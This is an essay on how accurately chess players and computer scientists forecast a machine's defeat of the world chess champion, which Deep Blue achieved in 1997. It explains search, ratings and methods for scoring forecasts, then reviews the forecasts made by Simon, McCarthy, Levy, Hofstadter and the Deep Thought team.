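# Chess players and computer scientists as forecasters of machine chess

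## The defeat of the world champion as the event forecast

For most of the history of computer chess, its famous goal was to build a machine that could beat the world champion. From the late 1950s until 1997, computer scientists and strong chess players publicly predicted when a machine would do it, or whether one ever would. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Because the event has a date, the predictions can be compared with it to see whether the chess players or the computer scientists foresaw it better.

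Neither group had an obvious advantage in forecasting. A grandmaster knew what it took to beat other grandmasters and could spot faults in a program's play that its programmers missed. The programmers knew how the machine arrived at its moves and had a fair idea how much faster next year's hardware would be. To judge how well either group used its knowledge, readers need to know roughly how chess programs work and how strong they were at the time of each forecast.

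### How a program chooses a move

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the basic design of a chess program in 1950, and later programmers kept its outline. The program generates its legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of this search in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At the end of each line, the program gives the position a number, called the evaluation, which is mostly a count of material. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the usual values in hundredths of a pawn as 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The program then adjusts the count for factors such as the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king.

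The program then works backward from these numbers, choosing the best move for itself on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Capturing a knight may look excellent at a depth of one ply but terrible at two if the opponent can reply by taking the queen.

The difficulty is the number of positions. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, put the number of moves in a typical position at about 38 in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). Each extra ply, or move by one side, therefore multiplies the work by 38. Four plies produce about two million positions, and eight produce more than four trillion.

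A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning makes the task manageable. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it a pawn ahead against any reply. It then examines a second move and finds that the first reply it checks would lose it a knight. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can drop it without examining the other replies. Pruning of this kind does not change the final choice of move, but it cuts the multiplier from 38 to about six, so a search of eight plies covers fewer than two million positions. Tournament rules typically allow two hours for 40 moves, or three minutes a move. Hsu and colleagues report that Hitech, a Carnegie Mellon machine of the mid-1980s, searched 120,000 positions a second. At that speed, three minutes would allow a depth of roughly nine plies, and a machine six times as fast would reach one more.

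A full-width search, commonly called brute force, covers every legal move to a given depth. (A search with alpha-beta pruning still counts, since the lines it skips cannot affect the result.) A selective search uses chess knowledge to pick out a few promising moves at each turn and ignores the rest, much as a human player does. Early versions of Chess, Northwestern University's program, searched selectively. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, a "plausible move generator" chose the best few moves and the search followed only those. Its programmers began a complete rewrite in 1973, and the resulting versions became the leading brute-force programs of the decade.

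A selective program can discard the winning move at the first step because the move fails its rules for plausibility. A full-width program examines every move within its search depth but nothing beyond it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a search that stops at the eighth ply, just after the machine appears to have won a knight for a pawn. If the opponent can recapture on the ninth, the machine will pursue a gain that does not exist. Programmers reduced this "horizon effect" by following sequences of captures until the position settled down. The Deep Thought team also extended the search wherever one side had only one good reply, which once allowed their earlier machine, ChipTest, to announce mate in 19 moves against a master. By the late 1980s, the strongest machines combined full-width search with selective extensions. Both players and programmers were still divided over whether brute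 force could ever be enough to beat a champion, and many of the forecasts depended on that question.

### Ratings and titles

Chess has an unusually good measure of strength, the Elo rating. It is a number that a player gains or loses according to results, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the score to expect between them. With a win counting one point and a draw half a point, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's should take this share of the points:

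expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal ratings give one half. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

An average tournament player has a rating of around 1500. Players loosely call anyone rated 2200 or higher a "master". The world chess federation, FIDE, awards the two highest titles, International Master and grandmaster, which according to Regan require ratings of 2400 and 2500. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800 and peaked at 2851.

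Most early machine ratings came from the United States Chess Federation, whose scale ran higher than FIDE's. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief designer of Deep Thought, estimated the difference at 70 to 100 points in a message to the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic bulletin for AI researchers. Deep Thought's American rating of 2552 in the summer of 1990 therefore corresponds to about 2450 to 2480 on FIDE's scale, just below the grandmaster threshold. Machine ratings were also uncertain because machines played few games against people. The American federation treats a rating based on 25 or fewer games as provisional, and several famous matches between champions and computers lasted two or six games.

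### How strong the machines were, and when

The table gives the dates to compare forecasts against. Ratings before 1990 are on the American scale, and all of them are approximate.

| Date | Event | Machine's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1967 | MacHack plays in human tournaments | 1240 to 1520 |
| 1979 | Northwestern's Chess passes the "expert" level | 2000 |
| 1982–83 | Belle becomes the first machine with a master's rating | 2200 to 2250 |
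| November 1988 | Deep Thought beats grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament | just over 2500 |
| October 1989 | Kasparov beats Deep Thought 2–0 | about 2550 |
| 1996 | Kasparov beats Deep Blue 4–2 | 2650 to 2750 |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ | about 2750 |

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a capable chess player, wrote MacHack. The program played its first tournament, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, in January 1967. It scored half a point from five games and received a provisional rating of 1239, according to a report in the magazine *Chess Life* reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2017). The report praised a couple of the program's combinations but classed it as a beginner. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, states that the half point came against a player rated 1412.

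MacHack improved quickly enough to win a prize in the bottom section of a later event. *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Kuck, 1968), a review of Greenblatt's paper, called MacHack the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game. Later accounts give it higher ratings. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* puts it at 1400, and Greenblatt, quoted by ChessBase, recalled 1523. The figures probably date from different points in the program's short career. By any of them, MacHack was at best an average tournament player. It was more than 1,000 points below the world champion, and the Elo formula predicts that a player that far behind will score less than one point in 300 games.

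The next fifteen years closed most of that gap. The Northwestern program passed 2000 in 1979, the year after David Levy, an International Master, had won his ten-year bet that no computer would beat him. Belle, a special-purpose machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, followed. Marsh's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* describes its full-width search, which reached four plies at first and eight by 1978. Her title gives the usual date for the master's rating, but a photograph caption at the museum, *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess Championship*, gives 1982. A programmer of the rival machine Cray Blitz offered a likely explanation in an online discussion, *Question about Program called Belle*: the certificate required a rating of 2200 over at least 24 games, and Belle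 received it at the 1983 world computer championship. The rating itself may well have come a year earlier, but the difference is too small to matter for judging forecasts.

In 1988 machines beat two grandmasters within about two months. Hitech defeated Arnold Denker, a former United States champion, by 3½ to ½ in a match that September. In *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, Berliner called this the first defeat of a grandmaster by a machine, but added that Denker was no longer as active as in his best years. Denker's rating of 2410 was below the level the title now requires.

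Larsen had once been a contender for the world title. His FIDE rating was 2560, and The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) gives his world ranking as 96th. Deep Thought beat him in the third round of a tournament in Long Beach, California, which The Spectator (1988) dates to 24–27 November, and tied for first place with grandmaster Tony Miles, scoring 6½ out of 8. Larsen's loss was the first by a grandmaster to a computer in regular tournament play, and after it nobody could reasonably maintain that computers were unable to beat grandmasters.

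On 22 October 1989 Kasparov won two exhibition games in New York against an experimental version of Deep Thought that could examine more than two million positions a second. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice*, he found the machine's mind "too straight and too primitive", while Murray Campbell, one of its builders, suspected a bug. Hsu and colleagues admitted that the play was disappointing but had not expected to win. By their own figures, Deep Thought was about 300 points below Kasparov's record rating, a gap at which the weaker player should score about 15 percent of the points, or 0.3 points over two games. The most likely score was therefore 2–0, which was weak evidence of how long the gap would last.

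Between that match and the next, the public evidence was mixed. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history by a grandmaster and a computer scientist, follows the Harvard Cup, an American series in which grandmasters played programs at 25 minutes a side. The computers scored 2½ of 16 points in 1989 and 12½ of 36 in 1995. The improvement was larger than those totals suggest, because the 1989 team included Deep Thought and Hitech, while the later teams were mostly commercial programs for small computers. Yet the grandmasters won every year, and a player who followed only this series could have felt fairly safe going into 1996.

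Deep Blue and Kasparov played their first match in 1996. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost one game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer at tournament speed. IBM's team then upgraded the machine extensively, and it won the rematch in May 1997.

### The two scoring dates

Most of the forecasts were about a machine defeating the reigning world champion in a match at tournament time controls. This happened in May 1997, so 1997 is the main date for scoring the forecasts. A machine's win in a single game in 1996 does not count, and neither do wins at faster time controls.

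A one-point margin over six games did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded Kasparov as champion in 2000, writes in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he is "absolutely convinced" Kasparov was still much the better player in 1997. A forecaster who had said that machines would *surpass* the best human by a certain year might fairly ask to be judged by a different measure.

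AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) compares the best human rating with the best machine rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. It dates the machines' lead to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, against Kasparov's 2851. The comparison is rough because the Swedish list rates programs largely on games against each other, and Regan points out that such games do not connect to the human rating system. But the date fits other evidence. Kramnik, then world champion, lost a six-game match to the program Deep Fritz that same year, and he thinks that by about 2010 no human had a chance.

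The year 2006 therefore serves as a check on the main date, 1997. A forecast that a machine would overtake the champion in 2000 was three years late measured against 1997 and six years early measured against 2006. The choice of date doesn't change the direction of the error for a forecast of 1970, which was too early, or 2010, which was too late.

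## What counts as a forecast, an expert and an error

Few people who talked about machine chess named both an event and a year. Others made bets, attached conditions, gave ranges of dates or said the event would never happen. To compare these statements with what happened in 1997, a scorer has to work out what each speaker claimed and which group the speaker belonged to, then measure every error the same way.

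### Forecasts, bets and hopes

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, define a prediction as anything that "constrains our expectation of the future". This includes conditional claims and claims that something is impossible. They recommend reducing each statement to a claim that events could prove wrong, without broadening or narrowing it to suit one side.

One message can contain several kinds of statement. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on an internet newsgroup for chess players, Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz, wrote that tactics would become nearly overwhelming if Deep Blue could search 14 plies. He doubted that it could but hoped that it would, and he guessed that a machine might beat the champion between 2010 and 2020. The first remark is a conditional forecast, which nobody can score unless the condition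 comes true. The hope isn't a forecast, because Hyatt didn't expect it to come true. Only the guess gives a date to compare with 1997, and its midpoint, 2015, is the fairest single year to use.

The best-known forecast is in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), a talk given in November 1957. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". Phelps noted in 1993 that FIDE did not allow machines to hold its titles, and Hyatt noted that FIDE would not sanction a title match. The rules did bar computers, so the forecast, read literally, could not fail. But the best program of 1967 was an average tournament player, and it would not have won the title even if the rules had allowed it to compete.

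Simon and Newell's prediction is best read as a claim about the machine's strength. Even so, people disagreed in 1997 about whether it had finally come true. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought that it arguably had. Crocker (1997) replied that a machine tuned to beat Kasparov would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the championship. Chabris (1997), a chess editor, called Deep Blue one of the greatest players of all time. Crocker's objection is reasonable, but it concerns the official title, which few forecasters had in mind. A claim about titles is best read as a claim about strength unless the forecaster gave the rules or the players' behavior as the reason. Paul Rubin did so in the 1993 discussion, answering "never" for a match because he thought a champion who had lost one game to a machine would refuse to play it again. He was wrong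 about this, since Kasparov lost a game in 1996 and still agreed to the rematch.

A bet contains two forecasts. In August 1968 John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, lost a friendly game to David Levy and told him that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not. He was earning £895 a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), so the offer was evidently serious. McCarthy's side of the bet is a forecast that a program would be able to beat Levy by August 1978, and Levy's is a forecast that it would not. We can't infer from either forecast which year the man thought most likely.

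A fair record of forecasts includes both predictions that a machine will succeed by a given date and predictions that it won't, but collectors tend to record only the first kind. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a dataset that listed a bet about machine intelligence by 2029 as a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, who had bet on the machine, but not as one by his opponent, Mitchell Kapor.

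Disputed quotations and claims made in hindsight deserve little or no weight as forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that Minsky denied the quotation at once and later said it was made up. After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admitted in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he had expected Kasparov to win easily, but added that human defeat had been inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007. His admission is useful evidence of what he had believed, but his claim of inevitability is not a forecast because he made it after the match.

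### Which event the forecaster meant

McCarthy's remark also shows how easily a forecast of one event can be retold as a forecast of another. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy recalls McCarthy saying that a program "could beat me". ChessBase's *Computer chess history* says the scientists predicted in 1968 that a computer would beat the world champion. That is a much bolder claim, and nothing in Levy's account suggests that McCarthy made it.

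Even "beat Levy" could mean winning a game or winning a match. Levy won the deciding match in August 1978 by 3½ to 1½, but he lost the fourth game after choosing a risky opening to see what would happen. If one game had been enough, McCarthy would have won the bet days before the deadline. Levy first lost a match to a machine at the end of 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0. By then Deep Thought had beaten Bent Larsen, who was about 200 rating points stronger than Levy had been in 1978. The date of Levy's defeat is therefore weak evidence of when machines reached his strength. He could lose only to a machine that someone had arranged for him to play, and he had given up competitive chess in 1978.

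Grandmaster strength is a better milestone than the champion's defeat because it doesn't depend on one person's schedule. This report dates it to 1988, when Larsen lost to a computer. Writers sometimes confuse the two milestones. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, states that Simon predicted a computer would beat "a grand master" within ten years, and that by his own account he was off by a factor of four. Simon's forecast was actually about the champion, and the factor of four fits only that milestone. Measured against 1988, he would have been off by a factor of about three.

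### Signed error and wait ratio

The simplest measure of a miss is the signed error:

signed error = predicted year − actual year

A negative error means that the forecast was too early, and a positive one that it was too late. The wait ratio compares the wait that the forecaster expected with the wait that followed:

wait ratio = (predicted year − year of forecast) / (actual year − year of forecast)

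A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too early. Both measures use whole calendar years and treat "within ten years" as a forecast of the tenth year, which minimizes the error of forecasts that turned out to be too early.

If a programmer had said in 1970 that machines would "conquer chess" in 1990, the forecast's score would depend on what "conquer chess" meant.

| Meaning | Actual year | Signed error | Wait ratio |
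| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmaster strength | 1988 | +2 years | 20/18, or 1.11 |
| Champion's defeat | 1997 | −7 years | 20/27, or 0.74 |

The same forecast can be slightly too late or clearly too early, depending on how it is read. The range is wider for McCarthy's remark. His error is zero if the computer only had to win one game against Levy, −11 years if it had to win a match, and −19 years if we accept the version in which it had to beat the world champion.

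Comparing forecasts from different decades requires both signed error and the wait ratio. In March 1993 Phelps guessed that a computer would perform at world-champion level by early 1994. He was three years too early and Simon and Newell were thirty years too early, but the wait ratio is 0.25 in both cases because each forecast allowed a quarter of the time needed. Signed error alone can make forecasts made shortly before the event look too good, since nobody speaking in 1993 could be more than four years too early, however poor their judgment. The ratio can make such forecasts look too bad. Hyatt's forecast of 2015 was 18 years too late, but his ratio is 5.5 because the true wait was only four years. One such figure can pull a group's average above 1 even when most of its members were too early, so the median is a safer summary.

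### Forecasts without a date

In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, Levy was sure he would win his bet. He was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would gain the International Master title before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The remark about the title was literally correct, because FIDE gave machines no titles, but Deep Thought was strong enough for one by 1988. The remark about science fiction amounts to a hedged "never". In a later interview with the magazine *Omni*, reproduced in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy instead said that a computer would become champion "in due course".

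Neither statement has a signed error because neither gives a year. "In due course" was true, but it would have been just as true if the machine had won in 1980 or 2080, so it gets credit only for direction. "Never" was false, and leaving it out makes the group look less skeptical than it was.

The 1993 newsgroup answers show how a mean can leave out a forecast of "never". If the people who did not specify meant a match, and Hyatt's range is counted as 2015, the seven answers are 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2015, 2020 and "never". Rubin's "never" can't be averaged, so the mean, 2006, covers only the other six. A median only requires putting the answers in order, and "never" is later than any year, so the median of all seven is 2008. This works as long as fewer than half the answers are "never". The published mean for the 1989 survey of players and programmers also leaves out at least one "never".

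A few very distant dates also shift a median less than a mean. When AI Impacts cleaned up a collection of forecasts about human-level AI, the mean moved from 2040 to 2046 while the median stayed at 2030 (AI Impacts, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*).

### Who counts as an expert

Playing chess, building programs and forecasting are different skills. Armstrong and Sotala warn that experts often make claims outside their own field, where they are generally no more accurate than anyone else. McCarthy and Levy both did this in their argument. McCarthy knew what researchers might achieve in ten years but was not a tournament player, while Levy knew how much there was to learn in chess but had only recently discovered that anyone did serious research on chess programs.

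A forecaster's record consists of many dated predictions that someone has scored, and hardly anyone in this history had such a record. Steven Edwards, a software engineer in the 1993 discussion, came closer than most. In 1985 he bet $50 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won with about a year to spare. He then went double or nothing on a program reaching world-champion status by the end of 1995, but one win was little evidence that he could forecast this next step, and no program reached it in time.

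Sorting forecasters carelessly into experts and non-experts can produce a false result. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' forecasts of human-level AI looked just like those of non-experts, and many people repeated the finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that it rested on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, including whether it relied on "expert authority", but the analysis used it to identify experts. Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

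This report classifies forecasters by their careers at the time of the forecast, before looking at what they predicted. A chess expert is someone with a FIDE title, a master's rating or a national championship. A computing expert is someone who held a research or teaching post in computing or had built a chess program. Richard Greenblatt was a capable player but not a master, so he counts only as a computing expert. Most of the newsgroup's contributors gave no credentials, so they belong to neither group.

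Levy only just meets both tests from the start. In 1968 he was the Scottish champion and had a junior post at Glasgow University, where he taught undergraduates to program, but he did not work on a chess program of his own until the late 1970s. Dual experts like him need a separate group, because putting them with the players or the programmers would credit one kind of knowledge with what may have come from the other. Adding them to each group in turn is still a useful check. If that changes which group is more accurate, the difference between the groups is too small to trust.

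### Why famous quotations cannot give an average

Even careful scoring can't correct for forecasts that nobody wrote down. Muehlhauser found nothing about the pace of progress in most early AI publications, and he suggests that skeptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. AI Impacts adds that people tend to state opinions they think others don't share, and that publishers prefer predictions of events close enough to worry about. It roughly estimates that public statements place human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. That figure may not hold for chess, where a forecast of "never" was also striking.

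Later collections of forecasts are also selective. AGIRecord, a website of AI forecasts, has a heading in its entry on Simon and Newell for why the prediction "is considered incorrect", which would not apply to an accurate forecast. The chess historian Edward Winter asked his readers to send in confident predictions about future world champions, and few readers would remember a hesitant one that turned out roughly right. After Deep Blue's win, Levy (1997) scored predictions about computer chess, but he started with those from the previous two decades, which excluded the optimistic ones from 1957 and 1968.

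This selection probably affects the two groups in opposite ways. Programmers' memorable mistakes are predicted dates that passed without a machine champion, while chess players' are boasts or claims that there would never be one. A collection of famous quotations would therefore make the programmers look too early and the players too late even if both groups had held the same range of opinions. It can show how accurate a particular person was and what arguments people used, but not the average error of either group. Measuring that requires asking everyone present and keeping the unremarkable answers too, as was done in the 1989 survey at a computer chess tournament, although that survey covered only people who attended.

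## What computer scientists predicted

The founders of computer chess explained how a machine might play, but they didn't predict when one would beat the champion. In his 1950 paper, which Hsu and colleagues quote, Shannon called chess "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult for satisfactory solution". That implies machines would eventually play well, but neither Shannon nor Alan Turing, who wrote an early chess program, gave a year for beating a champion. Simon and Newell made the first famous prediction with a date in 1957.

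### Ten years from 1957

Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957, at a banquet in Pittsburgh for operations researchers, who apply mathematics to running factories and other organizations. Very little of it was about chess. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints long extracts, in which Simon argues that his audience had mostly worked on problems with a known solution method, while managers spent most of their time on other problems, which they handled by judgment and rules of thumb, or "heuristics". He and Newell thought computers could now use heuristics too.

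Their main evidence was a program they had written with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, that searched for proofs in logic. Simon also mentioned machines that designed small electric motors, composed music and played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others that could handle "the rudiments of chess". He warned that successful examples were "still very few". Even so, these programs and the speed of research led him to predict that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

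This was a reasonable argument that a computer could learn to play chess well, but it didn't explain why ten years would be enough. For that, Simon needed to estimate how much a program that knew the rudiments of chess would have to improve to win the world title, and he didn't. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) puts machine chess at a rating of about 800 in 1956 and just over 2700 in 1997, an average gain of about 46 points a year. Programs would have had to gain about 190 points a year to reach 2700 by 1967.

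Simon and Newell's own chess program was poor support for a forecast about the world title. It was called NSS, after Newell, Shaw and Simon, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* it ran on the Johnniac computer in the late 1950s. Simon later admitted that it did not play well and had lost to a bright ten-year-old. This did not greatly disappoint its creators, who had written it to study how people choose moves. Hsu and colleagues state that programmers could not get a machine to observe all the rules of chess until 1958, which would mean that Simon predicted a machine champion before any machine had played a complete legal game.

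The deadline was 1967 if counted from the talk, which gives a signed error of −30 years and a wait ratio of 10/40, or 0.25. Sullivan counted from the paper's publication in 1958, which gives an error of −29 years and a ratio of 0.26.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician known for his work on optimization, attacked the predictions in a letter to the journal that had published them. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarized his view that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman was right that the chess prediction was incorrect, but we can't infer from his objection to a ten-year deadline when he thought a machine would win.

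### How Simon explained the miss

Simon never treated the error as a serious failure. In Stewart's interview *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), he claimed that the other three predictions had come true within the ten years and admitted only to being wrong about chess, "by a factor of four". Those three had left him some room to choose the test, unlike the chess prediction, since everyone could see that the champion was still human. To test the prediction about music, he had played recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians, who told him they found them aesthetically interesting.

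His "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected the excitement of the field to bring a huge increase in work on computer chess, and the increase never came. Interest grew slowly, and the first North American championship for chess programs, in 1970, attracted only eight entrants. But more work probably could not have made the forecast come true.

The team that succeeded was small. In March 1996 the Deep Blue programmer Joseph Hoane told Horgan (1996), in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the team had put in about 25 years of work in total. An organization could have afforded that much labor in 1957 but could not have bought the computing power. Shannon had thought it very optimistic to assume that a machine could examine a million positions a second, and Deep Blue examined 200 million a second in 1997. Its co-designer Murray Campbell told Horgan that nobody in the mid-1950s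 would have guessed that a machine needed even 100 million a second to play near the champion's level.

Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold over the period of his chart. That is about 23 doublings in 41 years, or one every 21 months. To fit the same growth into ten years, speed would have had to double about every five months. Part of the gain came from chips designed specially for chess, so more money and people might have brought the champion's defeat forward by several years, but hardly by thirty. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, recalls in her chapter *Herbert Simon* that he explained the missed predictions to her "not entirely convincingly".

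The way the machine won bothered Simon more than the delay. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, who wrote the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, reports that Simon was pleased in 1997 to see his prediction vindicated but disappointed that brute force had done it. The 1957 forecast had rested on programs that searched selectively, as people do. (Gobet also has Simon calling 30 years instead of 10 a small error factor. Thirty years was the error, and the wait was forty.)

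In print, Simon gave more credit to chess knowledge. Writing with Toshinori Munakata in August 1997, he pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since the 1996 match, which added a fraction of a ply to its search. He therefore attributed most of its improvement to better knowledge, as Seirawan and colleagues record. He may well be right about the final year, but the machine was already examining about 100 million positions a second before its knowledge improved.

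Simon was still defending the predictions a year later. In the e-mail exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for the source of the chess forecast. Simon replied that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in the same position, he would make them again for the same reasons. "Some people never seem to learn," he added. He evidently cared more about having foreseen the event than about the year. That is a defensible way to judge a visionary, but a forecast with a deadline should also be judged on whether the event happened in time.

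### Fewer dates in the 1970s

By the time Simon's deadline passed, computer scientists were naming easier targets. In 1968, McCarthy and the AI researcher Donald Michie bet only that a program would beat Levy, who was far below world-championship strength. The same year, the statistician Jack Good published *A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess*, a 29-point plan for a chess program. The five years were a timetable for research, not a forecast that a machine would beat the champion in 1973. The plan had little effect. Tony Marsland, a computer scientist who wrote a short history of the field (1990), found nobody who claimed to have based a program on such proposals. Some of Good's points were too naive, and programmers did not know how to carry out others.

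Simon remained bold. McCorduck quotes him as claiming in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any job a person could. If playing championship chess counts as a job, this implies a machine champion by 1985, with an error of −12 years and a wait ratio of 0.63. But he didn't mention chess, so it would be unfair to treat the claim as a second forecast.

Few dated forecasts by computer scientists survive from the 1970s, so it is hard to say how far their expectations fell. Simon told Stewart that the story of early excitement followed by long disappointment was a myth spread by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI. Dreyfus had emphasized the ten-year-old's victory over NSS and then lost to Greenblatt's program himself. The reason for optimism clearly changed. Hsu and colleagues describe one camp that wanted programs to play as people do and another that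 was willing to use any method that suited a computer. The first camp dominated early on, when the subject was mostly theory. The second became dominant in the 1970s, when programmers found that playing strength rose almost in a straight line with search depth, by about 200 rating points for each extra ply.

A straight line from MacHack's rating of about 1400 in 1967 to the Northwestern program's 2000 in 1979 rises 50 points a year and reaches 2800, roughly Kasparov's later level, in 1995. Using the lowest or highest figure for MacHack instead moves the date to 1992 or 1999. So anyone who extended the line in 1979 could have come within five years of the right date. The right line is easy to choose in hindsight, and nobody in 1979 could be sure that the trend would last, but it did. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress since the first program as fairly regular.

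AI researchers had not readily accepted that searching deeper could make up for knowing less about chess, an idea Marsland called counterintuitive. He thought perhaps the best evidence for it up to that time was Belle's convincing win in a 1980 playoff for the world computer championship.

The most famous denial by a computer scientist came in 1979 from Douglas Hofstadter, who taught computer science at Indiana University. He ended a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* with ten questions about the future of AI, and answered "No" to the question of whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He allowed that some program might one day do it, but thought it would have to be generally intelligent and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. His forecast for a program that only plays chess was therefore "never". Deep Blue only played chess, so he was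 wrong, though he had labeled his answer a speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

Hofstadter changed his view of chess before Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue. In February 1996, after the program had won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought, but that the progress of the previous decade had persuaded him it didn't. He later admitted that he would not have predicted that such a "boring" kind of program would defeat the champion.

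### The forecasts of 1990

Deep Thought's victories over grandmasters made people willing to predict dates again. Ken Thompson, Belle's co-designer, wrote in May 1990 that the defeat of the world champion was "in sight". In the same book, Marsland and his co-editor Jonathan Schaeffer wrote that defeating Kasparov might still take a few years but that humans must inevitably concede. They also thought that the people who made the ten-year forecast in the 1950s had grossly underestimated the complexity of human thought. None of these predictions is precise enough to score, although "a few years" suggests a date before 1997.

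*Deep Thought* (Leinecker, 1990), a short news item in the February issue of *Compute!* magazine, reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, expected a computer to be world champion within four years. His deadline was 1994, so his signed error is −3 years and his wait ratio is 4/7, or 0.57. Leinecker reported no reasons for the forecast. The association sponsored the North American computer championship, so Adams had some contact with the field, but it's uncertain whether he would meet a strict test for a computing expert.

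The Deep Thought team gave its reasons in full in October 1990. Its next machine, which the team expected to play its first game in 1992, would search about a billion positions a second, more than a thousand times as many as Deep Thought. Two figures convert this speed into a rating. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply takes about six times as much work, and each ply had been worth about 200 points. The gain from a faster machine is then

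rating gain ≈ 200 × log₆(speed increase)

Hsu and colleagues expected Deep Thought's successor to be a thousand times faster, which would let it search nearly four plies deeper and add almost 800 points to its rating. Deep Thought had been performing at a little over 2600 on the American scale, so the new machine should reach about 3400, which they put at 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought that speed alone would make it a serious challenger and that other planned improvements would allow it to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

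If the prediction is scored as a forecast of 1992, it has a signed error of −5 years and a wait ratio of 2/7, or 0.29. That score is somewhat harsh, because "perhaps as soon as" suggests the earliest likely date rather than the most likely one. But the team gave no later date, and readers naturally remembered 1992.

The forecast of a 3400 rating drew criticism at once. Pierre Nolot, who wrote a commentary for the French edition of the article, pointed out that its conclusion was oddly modest. A 3400 player would take about 24 points from 25 games against a 2800 player, so the team should have predicted that its machine would crush the champion, not merely threaten him. Nolot himself thought that strategy mattered more than tactics at the highest level and that the machine would probably still have none in 1992. Jean-Marc Alliot, whose own work involved running programs in parallel, passed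 these comments on to Hsu in a newsgroup message, *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (Alliot, 1990). Alliot sided with the team and expected Deep Thought to be able to beat a champion in a few years. Hsu replied that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that he and his colleagues had reservations about it.

Campbell made a similar defense in 1996, when Horgan asked him why the machine had not reached a rating of 3200 by 1992. He replied that the team had never predicted this and that many people had misread a graph in the article, whose wording was carefully conditional. The rating did depend on the old trend continuing, but the date was a separate statement, which that condition does not excuse. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, admitted that the project had taken longer than expected.

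The delay was mostly in building the machine. Three people could not finish a computer with a thousand chess chips by 1992, and meanwhile built a smaller one with up to 24 chips, which examined three to five million positions a second. Even the Deep Blue of 1997 reached only a fifth of the planned speed.

The rule for converting speed into rating also overestimated the gain. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which by the formula should have added about 620 points and produced a rating of around 3100 on FIDE's scale. Its actual strength was probably nearer 2750, so extra plies were evidently worth less at this level than in the 1970s. The machine did not, however, need a rating anywhere near 3400 to win a match.

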